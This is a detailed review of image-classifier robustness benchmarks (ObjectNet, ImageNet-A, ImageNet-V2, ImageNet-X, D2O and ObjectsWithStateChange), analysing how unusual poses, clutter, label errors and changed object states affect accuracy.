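Their method would produce gaps in accuracy between settings even if the settings had no effect on the network. They ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged the results at each rank across classes. Ranking within classes makes sense because the best camera angle for a plate may be the worst for a bottle, and a plain average would hide both effects. But each class has only about 164 photographs to divide among the settings, and accuracy on a few dozen photographs varies by chance, so the ranking partly sorts the settings by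 luck.

The effect of luck is easy to estimate. Suppose a network has the same true accuracy $p$ in all $k$ settings, with $n$ photographs in each. The expected gap between the best and the worst is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \approx d_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $d_k$ is the average spread between the highest and lowest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.69 for three draws and 2.06 for four). The table uses $p = 0.29$, ResNet-152's overall accuracy.

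| Condition | Settings | Photographs per setting in one class | Gap expected from luck alone | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 10 points | 15 points |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | about 90 points | 20 points |

(With three photographs per setting the formula no longer works, so the rotation figure comes from direct calculation. Usually at least one of the 50 rotations would have all three photographs right, and many would have none right.)

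Luck could therefore account for nearly all of the background gap. Classes with very low accuracy vary less, which would lower the luck figures by a point or two when averaged over all 113 classes, but any effect of the background would still be small. The viewpoint gap is larger than luck alone would produce. Because independent sources of variation add as squares, a real gap of about $\sqrt{15^2 - 10^2} \approx 11$ points would fit the published figure.

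The rotation gap, by contrast, is oddly small. Ranking 50 rotations with three photographs each should give a gap several times larger than 20 points, even if rotation had no effect. The published figure must come from a coarser grouping or from only part of the ranking, but Barbu and colleagues don't explain which. They warn that some classes lack photographs for some rotations.

These gaps may also understate the effect of pose. A chair lying on its back and photographed from above looks much like an upright chair photographed from the front. If the 50 rotations describe how the object sits in the room, each one mixes ordinary and strange appearances, depending on the camera angle, and averaging over those angles hides part of the difference.

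Barbu and colleagues also state that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the better-performing settings. This is weak evidence for their explanation. Each class has about 164 photographs for 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations of the three conditions, so most combinations have none. Keeping the best combinations therefore partly means keeping the photographs the network happened to get right. The published gaps between settings also look too small for such a recovery. If an average setting lies about halfway between the worst and the best, moving to the best one in all three conditions would add 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 25 points, well short of the 40 to 45 lost.

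A cleaner test would choose each class's best setting using half of its photographs and measure the gap on the other half, so that chance differences in the first half wouldn't inflate the gap.

### Retraining on ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their licence's ban on training with the photographs, retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them and testing it on others. They argued that a few examples should be enough if the network only had to get used to phone pictures of messy homes.

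| Training photographs per class | Top-1 accuracy, 113 shared classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

The paper compares its ten-point gain from eight photographs per class with a survey of eleven other datasets, where eight per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. The survey seems to have measured its gain against a baseline of one photograph per class, on classes that were often new to the network, which left more room for improvement. But even with as many as 64 photographs per class, half the answers in the paper's own test were still wrong.

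The last layer only weighs the patterns that earlier layers have extracted, so retraining it can't do much if those layers respond poorly to a kettle that is on its side, small, badly lit or surrounded by other things. The test therefore counts against the idea that ObjectNet differs from ImageNet only superficially, but it can't isolate pose as the cause. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to image quality or pose, because the retrained layer also learns how ObjectNet uses labels such as "plate".

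### Clutter and the object's box

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original test confuses object recognition with object detection. Recognition means naming an object that largely fills the picture, while detection means finding and naming each object in a scene. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up. If a network labels a photograph of a kettle beside a toaster as "toaster", ObjectNet counts the label as wrong even though the photograph contains a toaster.

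Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

Borji used his own code for both scores in that comparison because the original code was not yet public, and his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones. Measured against the published scores, the boxes recovered only about 10 to 15 points. In the most favourable case he considered, boxes would add about 30 points to the best published result, which would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. He agreed with the original conclusion that the networks do very badly on ObjectNet, and repeated the analysis in a later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021).

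A separate test with the same boxes, reported in an appendix to *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), found a much smaller effect. The paper describes a family of large networks from Google. For the five networks trained only on the standard ImageNet pictures, cropping the photographs to the boxes raised top-1 accuracy by 4.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest network went from 30.8% to 35.1% and the largest from 36.0% to 41.6%. Top-5 accuracy rose by about 7 points.

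The difference probably comes from how each test prepared the whole photographs. The usual procedure shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle. *Big Transfer (BiT)* resized the shorter side to 512 pixels and cut out a 480-pixel square, so a mug in the middle of a kitchen covers four times as many pixels. Enlarging the mug further by cropping to its bounding box then helps less.

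Other results suggest that object size matters. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) point out that random cropping during training makes objects look larger than they do in the standard test crop. For most of their networks, changing the test resolution alone significantly raised accuracy on ObjectNet. They picked the best of eight resolutions for each network after seeing the scores, so the gain is an upper limit on what a user could expect. Boxes therefore both remove the clutter and enlarge the object. They also supply the object's location, and only a person who already knew the answer could have drawn them.

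In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave networks many crops of each photograph, at different scales and positions. They counted an answer as correct if the network was right on any crop. With the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 36.18% to 69.60%. The researchers call clutter a major reason for errors on ObjectNet.

The 69.60% partly reflects the number of attempts allowed. Thirty-six random guesses would be right 31.85% of the time, and extra attempts help on any dataset. On ImageNet, the same procedure raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.75% to 94.46%, so the gap between the two datasets shrank from about 40 points to 25. The 69.60% also relies on the correct label to choose among the crops. When Taesiri and colleagues combined ResNet-50's predictions over zoomed-in crops without using the label, accuracy on ObjectNet fell slightly,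 to between 34% and 35%. Enlarging the middle of every photograph did help the ImageNet-trained networks, which again suggests that the object's size contributes to the failures, as well as its surroundings.

Borji assumed that ObjectNet's photographs were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but said he hadn't measured this. Taesiri and colleagues measured it by counting objects with an automatic detector. They found more objects per picture in ObjectNet, but the difference was only modestly significant ($p$ = 0.018 and 0.037 at two detector settings). With thousands of pictures from each dataset, such values usually mean a small difference. When they compared ImageNet with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had got wrong, the $p$-value was below $10^{-230}$.

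Barbu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Borji. Their original article partly answers the criticism, describing the objects as largely centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as "not particularly cluttered". But they gave workers no instructions about clutter and left controls for it to future versions of the dataset. Without such controls, nobody can compare a tipped-over kettle on a bare table with the same kettle on a cluttered one.

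### How much of the gap comes from pose?

Clutter and framing together probably account for 5 to 15 of the 40 to 45 points lost. The lower figure comes from high-resolution networks, whose input already shows the object at a good size. The higher one comes from comparing Borji's scores on boxed objects with the published scores for whole photographs. His own estimate of 20 to 30 points seems too high, because the whole-photograph scores he used were unusually low. The effect of room type is little larger than chance in the ranking could produce.

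The gaps between settings allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop is due to pose. If the true viewpoint gap is 11 points, the average camera angle loses five or six points compared with the best. The published rotation gap, if accurate, adds another ten. Together they make about 15 points, or a third of the drop. The true share could be well above that if averaging over camera angles hides part of the effect, or below it if chance inflated the rotation gap too.

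The rest is harder to attribute to a cause. ObjectNet shows objects that people happen to own, while ImageNet shows what people chose to photograph and put online, and no experiment has separated the effect of the objects' appearance from that of their pose. Borji noticed a helmet and an orange that looked very unlike typical ones, as well as packages that a person could identify only by reading the text on them. He also found mislabeled images and classes that are easy to confuse, such as a bath towel and a dishrag, but he didn't count either. Djolonga and colleagues argue that the correct label may be hard to define because the pictures contain so much. They therefore consider ObjectNet more than a covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the correct label for a given image does not.

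These causes also interact, so their shares needn't add up to the total. A network might recognise an upright kettle on a crowded counter and a tipped-over one on a bare table, yet fail on a tipped-over kettle on a crowded counter. ObjectNet's records would allow a more direct measurement than the published one. The dataset lists the rotation and camera angle requested for each photograph, and Borji's boxes remove most of the clutter. Researchers could decide in advance which poses are ordinary for each class, such as a kettle standing upright and seen from the side, and compare boxed photographs of those poses with boxed photographs of the others.

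## What do other robustness benchmarks say about unusual views?

Of the many other test sets built to find where ImageNet classifiers fail, four are relevant to unusual views. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network got wrong, ImageNet-V2 repeats the original test with new pictures, and D2O collects odd-looking objects. ImageNet-X labels how each ImageNet picture differs from typical ones. Early networks' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and nearly 90 on ImageNet-A. These drops don't measure the effect of unusual views, because nobody set the objects' poses as ObjectNet's photographers did. Only ImageNet-X has labels for pose, and networks do better than average on the pictures whose main difference is pose.

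### ImageNet-A: photographs that a network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 of ImageNet's classes, leaving out those that overlap or are hard to tell apart, so that any mistake would be serious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife, and kept only the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Building a test set from a chosen model's mistakes in this way is called adversarial filtering.

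The paper gives the number of dragonfly pictures left after each step.

| Step | Dragonfly pictures left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Remove pictures that two ResNet-50s label correctly on any of ten crops, or to whose correct class either gives a probability above 15% | 8,925 |
| Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion between two classes | 1,452 |
| Pick clear pictures of a single class by hand | 80 |

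ImageNet-A has 7,500 unedited photographs in 200 classes. The graduate students who built it could correctly label an estimated 90% of them. Networks trained on ImageNet usually score 90% or more on ordinary pictures of these classes, but far less on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| VGG-19 | 2.11% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
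| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described the mistakes they saw. Some networks overgeneralized a visual pattern, mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) or a digital clock for a calculator. Others relied on colour and texture, or on things that often appear near an object, such as snow for a shovel and wood for a nail. Across pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The researchers don't mention unusual views or states among these mistakes. Some of the pictures surely show them, but the researchers didn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

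### Why selecting failures can't show how common they are

Even a careful count would not reveal how often an unusual view makes a network fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unusual} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unusual})\,P(\text{unusual})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Counting the unusual views in a set of failures gives, at best, $P(\text{unusual} \mid \text{wrong})$, the share of failures that are unusual views. The failure rate on unusual views is $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unusual})$, which also depends on the pictures that the filter removed.

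Suppose 10% of the photographs in a collection show unusual views, and a network gets 50% of those wrong but only 10% of the rest. It then gets 14% of all the photographs wrong, and 36% of its failures show unusual views. Now suppose 36% of the photographs in another collection show unusual views, and the network gets 14% wrong whatever the view. Again, 36% of the failures show unusual views, although the view has no effect on the error rate. After filtering leaves only the failures, nobody could tell these two collections apart.

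The dragonfly figures don't give a failure rate either. About 11% of the downloads passed the first filter, but some of those may have had wrong labels or shown no visible dragonfly. The filter was also stricter than ordinary scoring, because it removed pictures that the networks classified correctly on only one crop. The final count of 80 depended on how much time the students had, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have picked hundreds more.

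Filtering also distorts comparisons between networks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend, which they call a "knee", at ResNet-50. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. The bend is there because Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to filter the images. If they had used AlexNet, the bend would presumably have appeared at AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-50 would have looked quite robust. So the rise from 2.17% to 28.2% partly reflects how much a network's mistakes differ from ResNet-50's.

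Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A's failure cases, about 30 pictures per class, but its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%. On ObjectNet, by contrast, training on 16 pictures per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy by 16 points. One possible explanation is that ImageNet-A's pictures are hard for many different reasons, so learning from some helps little with the others.

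Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from how its photographs frame their objects. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the middle of each picture, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. The starting score is almost zero because they used a standard ResNet-50, much like the models used to filter the dataset. In their test with many crops per picture, accuracy was about 25 points higher at the central position than at the worst of the other eight, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on most of the other datasets. They warn that a network could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting any better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

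### D2O: odd objects that no network selected

Borji, who also reanalyzed ObjectNet, objected that ImageNet-A measures only the worst case. For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023), he therefore collected both easy and hard pictures without using a classifier to choose them. He searched Flickr and Google with queries that named places, materials, decades and odd appearances ("odd helmet"), and added pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. D2O has 8,060 images in 36 categories, 29 of which correspond to ImageNet classes. Most images show one main object, and three annotators agreed with every label.

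Ten networks averaged about 30% top-1 accuracy on the 29 categories that D2O shares with ImageNet. On the 11 of those categories that also appear in ImageNet-A, they averaged about 5% on ImageNet-A's pictures. The best network on D2O scored about 60%, which Borji compares with a record of 91% on ImageNet, but a different network held that record. The network that scored 60% on D2O gets 85.4% on ImageNet, a difference of about 25 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the D2O score covers 29 categories and the ImageNet score covers 1,000.

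D2O's average combines several kinds of difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unusual views. Borji says he favoured odd items, and the images include paintings, cartoons, clip art and objects made of clay or wire. He reports that networks often failed on drawings, unusual objects and pictures with more than one candidate for the main object. Kites were the hardest category, and networks often mistook them for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas. A failure on an upside-down cartoon umbrella could come from the drawing style as easily as from the angle, and D2O has no records that would separate the two. A "miscellaneous" category of 576 images includes objects seen from odd viewpoints, but also camouflaged animals, optical illusions and Lego models. Borji tested commercial image-tagging services on that category and reported one score for all of it.

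He cut out the labelled object from 393 ImageNet-A photographs, covering the 11 shared categories, and ran the ten networks on the cut-outs. Accuracy rose in every category, even though the cut-outs were less sharp. Clutter therefore explains part of the low scores on ImageNet-A, although cropping also makes the object larger, as it did with the boxes on ObjectNet. Cropping doesn't change an object's pose, so pose alone can't have caused the errors that cropping fixed.

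### ImageNet-V2: the original test repeated

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 to test whether classifiers would keep their scores on new pictures gathered by the original method. They did not deliberately include odd pictures. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, and asked the workers to select every picture that contained the class.

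At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some of the original validation pictures, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each original class. They then drew ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, to match that distribution.

Networks lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on this set. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Overuse of the old test set doesn't seem to explain the drop, because newer networks, which had had more chances to adapt to that set, lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues then made two more test sets from the same candidate pictures, using only those that workers had selected more often.

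| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, although all three sets came from the same source and had correct labels. Networks do worse on pictures that workers often pass over, so a strict vote makes a test easier. This fits the earlier guess that ImageNet's voting rule kept out some pictures taken from odd angles, but nobody has shown that workers passed over the harder pictures because of their angles. Recht and colleagues list unusual poses as one possible cause, along with object size and effects such as black-and-white filters, and they tested none of these.

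Much of the drop comes from chance in the voting. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of workers who would select a picture. If seven out of ten workers select a new picture from Flickr, its true share is likely to be below 70%, because most Flickr candidates are poor and chance probably raised its vote count. An original ImageNet picture with the same seven votes is likely to have a higher true share, because it had already passed an earlier vote. Matching the two by their votes therefore fills the new set with slightly worse pictures.

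In a simplified model of this process, Engstrom and colleagues let the true frequencies $s$ follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in ImageNet. With $n$ votes per picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

If $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 10 votes give a mixture of 71% ImageNet-like pictures and 29% unfiltered Flickr pictures. With 40 votes, the unfiltered share falls to 9%.

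With 40 new votes per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Unusual poses could account for part of that remainder. They could also account for part of the drop that the correction removed, since workers may be less likely to select a picture taken from an odd angle.

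### ImageNet-X: how each picture differs from typical ones

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people record what was unusual about ImageNet's existing pictures. An annotator saw each picture next to three prototypes, the pictures of that class that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with the highest probability. The annotator ticked any of 16 factors on which the picture differed from them, such as pose, background, size, colour, shape or an object in the way, and described the differences in words. Each picture had one annotator, and the annotations cover all 50,000 validation pictures and 12,000 training pictures.

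Annotators ticked "pose" for 39,862 of the validation pictures, or 80%. The definition covers any pose or position in the frame that differs from the prototypes', so the 80% can include ordinary views, such as a dog that faces left or stands near the edge. To find the main difference in each picture, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a language model to compare the ticked factors with the written description and kept the closest match. By this measure, pose was the main factor for 15,031 pictures, or 30%.

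They then measured how often networks fail on each factor:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the factor is associated with more errors than average. For pose, the ratio was about 0.7 to 0.8 in experiments with ResNet-50. If a network gets 24% of all pictures wrong, a ratio of 0.75 means it gets only 18% wrong when pose is the main difference. Differences in texture, differences in subcategory (such as an unusual breed), and objects blocking the view were associated with the most errors, at about twice the average rate for a vision transformer. The pattern was similar across more than 2,000 models.

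This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from Alcorn and colleagues' renderings, because the two tests cover very different ranges of pose. The renderings included buses standing on their noses, while ImageNet's pictures mostly show objects as people like to photograph them, and the most common one-word descriptions included "front-view", "side-view" and "facing-left". It also matters that each picture was assigned a single main factor. If a dog is both lying down and half hidden behind a sofa, the error may be attributed to the sofa, while the pictures under "pose" are often those with no more serious problem. (Counting every ticked factor gave broadly the same results, but then "pose" includes four-fifths of the pictures.) ImageNet-X is good evidence that the ordinary variation in pose within ImageNet causes little trouble. To measure the effect of rare angles, somebody would have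 to separate them from the rest of the "pose" group.

The factor closest to object state is "shape". Annotators marked it for only 1,889 pictures, under 4%, and networks did worse than average on pictures where it was the main difference. The annotations don't distinguish a folded umbrella from a teapot of unusual design, since both would fall under "shape".

Scores on the other benchmarks are also more closely related to the shape factor than to pose. Across models, performance on ImageNet-A correlated most strongly with the error ratios for texture (0.96), shape (0.96) and small objects (0.94). Performance on ObjectNet correlated most strongly with those for texture, subcategory and shape. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't explain why any particular picture is hard, but they don't support the idea that pose is the main difficulty in ImageNet-A.

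Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also tested data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures. They trained many copies of ResNet-50, changing only the strength of one alteration and the random seed. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, made the networks more robust to dark pictures and unusual colours, but it raised the error ratio for pose from about 0.78 to about 0.82. Blurring the training pictures also raised the pose error ratio, while cropping them more severely lowered it.

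They conclude that colour jitter hurts robustness to pose, but the pose ratio can rise without any new errors on the pose pictures. A network with an overall error rate of 24% and a pose ratio of 0.78 gets 18.7% of the pose pictures wrong. If colour jitter cut the overall error rate to 23% by helping only with other pictures, the pose ratio would rise to 0.81. Comparing the plain error rates on pose pictures with and without jitter would show whether jitter did any harm.

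### How far could wrong labels explain the low scores?

Some apparent failures are mistakes in the labels. Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017), in *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, sorted 400 ImageNet pictures that a strong group of networks had misclassified. The label was incorrect for 19.8% of them. In another 21.8% the labelled object wasn't prominent, and in 15.2% the network's answer meant nearly the same as the label. These three groups make up more than half of the failures, although one observer did all the sorting.

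The most thorough check of ImageNet's labels so far is Volkov, Kisel and colleagues' *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from several models, relabelled the whole validation set and drew boxes around the objects that stood out. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes.

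Yet the new labels hardly change the scores of networks trained on ImageNet. EfficientNetV2 rose from 87.07% to 88.23%, and EVA-02, the best network tested, from 91.33% to 91.38%. Chat models that accept pictures gained 5 to 6 points. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same contrast on 625 of the classes. A likely reason is that ImageNet networks learn the dataset's labelling patterns along with its objects, so they often give the original label even when it is wrong.

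Adversarial filtering increases the share of mislabelled pictures in a dataset. If somebody has labelled a damselfly "dragonfly" and the network correctly doesn't classify it as a dragonfly, the filter counts this as a failure and keeps the picture. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly downloads had wrong labels, nearly all of those 814 pictures would pass the filter, and they would make up about 9% of the 8,925 survivors. The students' checks by hand should have removed most of them.

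Volkov and colleagues estimated how many label errors remain in ImageNet-A and other derived test sets. They took the pictures for which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer, and measured how often the label differed from that answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models are wrong together on the relabelled ImageNet pictures.

| Test set | Pictures | Estimated wrong labels | Share |
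|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |

They call these figures lower bounds because the method ignores pictures on which the two models disagree. But the method also assumes that both models make the same mistake no more often than they do on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that mislead networks, so the true number there could be below the reported figure.

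Wrong labels can't account for the low scores on ImageNet-A. If ResNet-50 were right on all 433 of those pictures, its accuracy would rise only from about 2% to 8%. The estimate for ObjectNet is also tiny compared with the drop of 40 to 45 points. Wrong labels could matter more for ImageNet-V2, where the drop is smaller, but only to the extent that the new set has more of them than the original.

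### What each benchmark varies and controls

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing one kind of change at a time. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) describes a set of natural images for testing six factors separately: shape, 3D pose, texture, surroundings, weather and objects blocking the view. The table compares the set's design with those of the other test sets.

| Test set | What varies | What the builders controlled or recorded | Can it tie an error to view or state? |
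|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Anything that made ResNet-50 fail | One class per picture, checked by hand | No |
| ImageNet-V2 | Nothing on purpose | Source, upload period and, imperfectly, selection frequency | No |
| ImageNet-X | The natural variety of ImageNet's validation pictures | 16 recorded factors, none controlled | View only loosely, because "pose" includes position; state only as part of "shape" |
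| D2O | Style, material, setting and general oddness | One main object in most pictures | No |
| ObjectNet | Rotation, camera angle and room | Random choice of all three | View in part; state hardly at all |
| *OOD-CV-v2* | Six factors, tested individually | Which factor is unusual | View, yes; state only as far as "shape" covers it |

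## Do classifiers recognise objects that are closed, folded, crumpled or deflated?

Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy an ImageNet classifier loses when an object is closed, folded or deflated. Researchers use many names for such changes, so a test may exist that is hard to find. The published evidence is a few examples, plus experiments on networks trained on other data or for other tasks. In those experiments, networks usually named the kind of object correctly in a changed state, but they were much worse at naming the state.

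Many studies discuss the ability to name an object despite its state together with the ability to name the state. The first means answering "umbrella" for both an open umbrella and a rolled one, and the second means answering "open" for one and "closed" for the other. A network that ignored everything that changes when an umbrella closes could name the object perfectly but could not name the state. ImageNet has no labels for states, so its classifiers only need to name the object.

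### How a change of state differs from a rotation

Rotating an object moves all its points together. If $R$ is the rotation and $t$ the shift, a point $p$ moves to $Rp + t$, and the distance between any two points stays the same:

$$\|(Rp_i + t) - (Rp_j + t)\| = \|p_i - p_j\|$$

Rotating an object and moving the camera around it change its image in the same way, and neither changes the object's shape. Closing an umbrella does change its shape, bringing the tips of opposite ribs from about a metre apart to a few centimetres apart. A network could therefore recognise an open umbrella from every direction and still fail on a closed one.

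Some pictures of an object in different states look alike, but only from particular angles. For example, an open laptop photographed from directly behind its raised lid appears as much the same flat rectangle as a closed one photographed from above.

Objects also differ in how many states they have. A laptop has one hinge, so a single angle describes its state. A sheet with ten independent creases, each either flat or folded, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and each state can appear in any pose.

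The table lists five ImageNet classes whose objects change shape a lot. The last column is a guess based on how the objects are built, not a measurement.

| Class | Changed state | What a camera can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Accordion | Bellows shut | Keyboard, buttons and the edges of the bellows |
| Folding chair | Folded flat | Legs and seat, pressed together |
| Umbrella | Rolled up | Handle and a strip of fabric |
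| Balloon (the large kind that carries people) | Deflated | A sheet of coloured fabric |
| Parachute | Packed | A bag |

A closed accordion should be fairly easy to recognise. A packed parachute is not a fair test, since most people would call it a backpack, which is another ImageNet class.

### Object states in ImageNet and ObjectNet

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotators mark 16 factors in ImageNet pictures, but object state was not one of them. The annotators also gave one-word descriptions, and none of the twenty most common names a state such as "open" or "folded". Changed states could still be common within the classes where they matter. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of umbrellas, so even if all of them were closed, "closed" might not be among the twenty most common descriptions.

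ImageNet's labels are less accurate for the factors that networks struggle with, so wrong labels may explain some of the errors on "shape", the factor closest to an object being closed, folded, crumpled or deflated.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) sorted by hand every apparent mistake that a strong vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. After they removed cases where the network was right or the label was doubtful, 378 mistakes remained. They attributed 7.9% of these (about 30) to an untypical example of the class, such as a stove that the network called a "hamper".

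That category would include a folded chair, but it also includes odd designs, and Vasudevan and colleagues didn't count states separately. Two of their examples do involve an object's form. The network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of their outline, and the reviewers considered this a serious mistake. It also labelled an unbaked bagel "bagel" where ImageNet's label was "dough", which the reviewers found reasonable. A change of state can therefore also change the correct label, and when it does, a different answer isn't a failure.

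We can infer little about ordinary ImageNet classifiers from the small number of such mistakes, because this network had trained on a far larger collection of pictures before ImageNet, and ImageNet may contain few objects in unusual states. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting and applied it to 962 models. For untypical examples, however, their method relies on Vasudevan and colleagues' annotations, which cover pictures that very strong networks got wrong. If a weaker network fails on a rolled umbrella that the strong ones recognise, the method wouldn't attribute the error to the umbrella's form.

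In ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues fixed the state of only five classes, such as "drawer (open)". Each of these classes has only one state, so researchers can't use them to compare a classifier's accuracy on the same object in different states. The umbrella class specifies no state, so workers could photograph their umbrellas open or closed, and the dataset doesn't record which they chose.

While drawing boxes around ObjectNet's objects for *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji noticed that some objects, such as fans, look very different in motion. He also found some classes easy to confuse, such as T-shirts and sweaters. Folding probably makes clothes like these harder to tell apart because it hides their sleeves and hems, but Borji didn't measure how often folding led to a mistake.

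### The same mug with different contents

The closest thing to a controlled test is in *3DB* (2021), which describes a program that renders 3D models while varying one condition at a time. The test changed what was inside a coffee mug. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 was less accurate on the mug when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network was partly relying on the drink.

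One experiment rendered a mug containing different mixtures of water, milk and coffee from the same set of viewpoints. The network's prediction stayed the same for all the mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and other mixtures shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

The experiment isolates its cause well because the mug, view and size stay fixed. The 20.7% figure is based on a strict measure, since a viewpoint counts as unstable if even one mixture gets a different answer. More importantly, the mug keeps its shape, so the result shows that the network is sensitive to an object's condition but not how well it recognises folded or closed objects.

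### Known objects in new states

In *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations*, Sarkar and Kak describe ObjectsWithStateChange, a dataset they built to test whether networks can name objects in different states. It has 11,328 smartphone photographs of 331 household objects in 21 categories. It shows umbrellas open, closed, tied and hanging up, and clothes on a hanger, folded and in a heap on the floor. Ties are knotted, loose or rolled, and some vegetables are whole, peeled or chopped.

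The researchers randomly assigned a quarter of each object's states to the test set and the rest to the training set. This gave 7,900 training photographs and 3,428 test photographs. A network might train on an umbrella when it is open and when it is hanging up, then have to recognise the same umbrella rolled up on a table.

The networks had to name an object's category, such as "umbrella", out of 21, and identify the individual object out of 331, which means telling one red T-shirt from another. The table gives accuracy when each prediction uses a single test photograph. All five methods were trained on ObjectsWithStateChange, and the first four were originally developed to cope with changes of pose.

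| Method | Correct category | Correct individual object |
|---|---|---|
| PI-CNN | 82.6% | 25.4% |
| PI-Proxy | 84.5% | 27.1% |
| PI-TC | 81.6% | 42.0% |
| PiRO | 88.1% | 69.0% |
| Sarkar and Kak's method | 89.4% | 77.6% |

Naming the category is the task most like an ImageNet classifier's, and even the weakest method did it correctly more than four times out of five. But unlike a standard ImageNet classifier, these networks had trained on photographs of the same 331 objects in several states and had only 21 categories to choose from. A network could recognise a rolled umbrella by its fabric because it had already seen that umbrella open.

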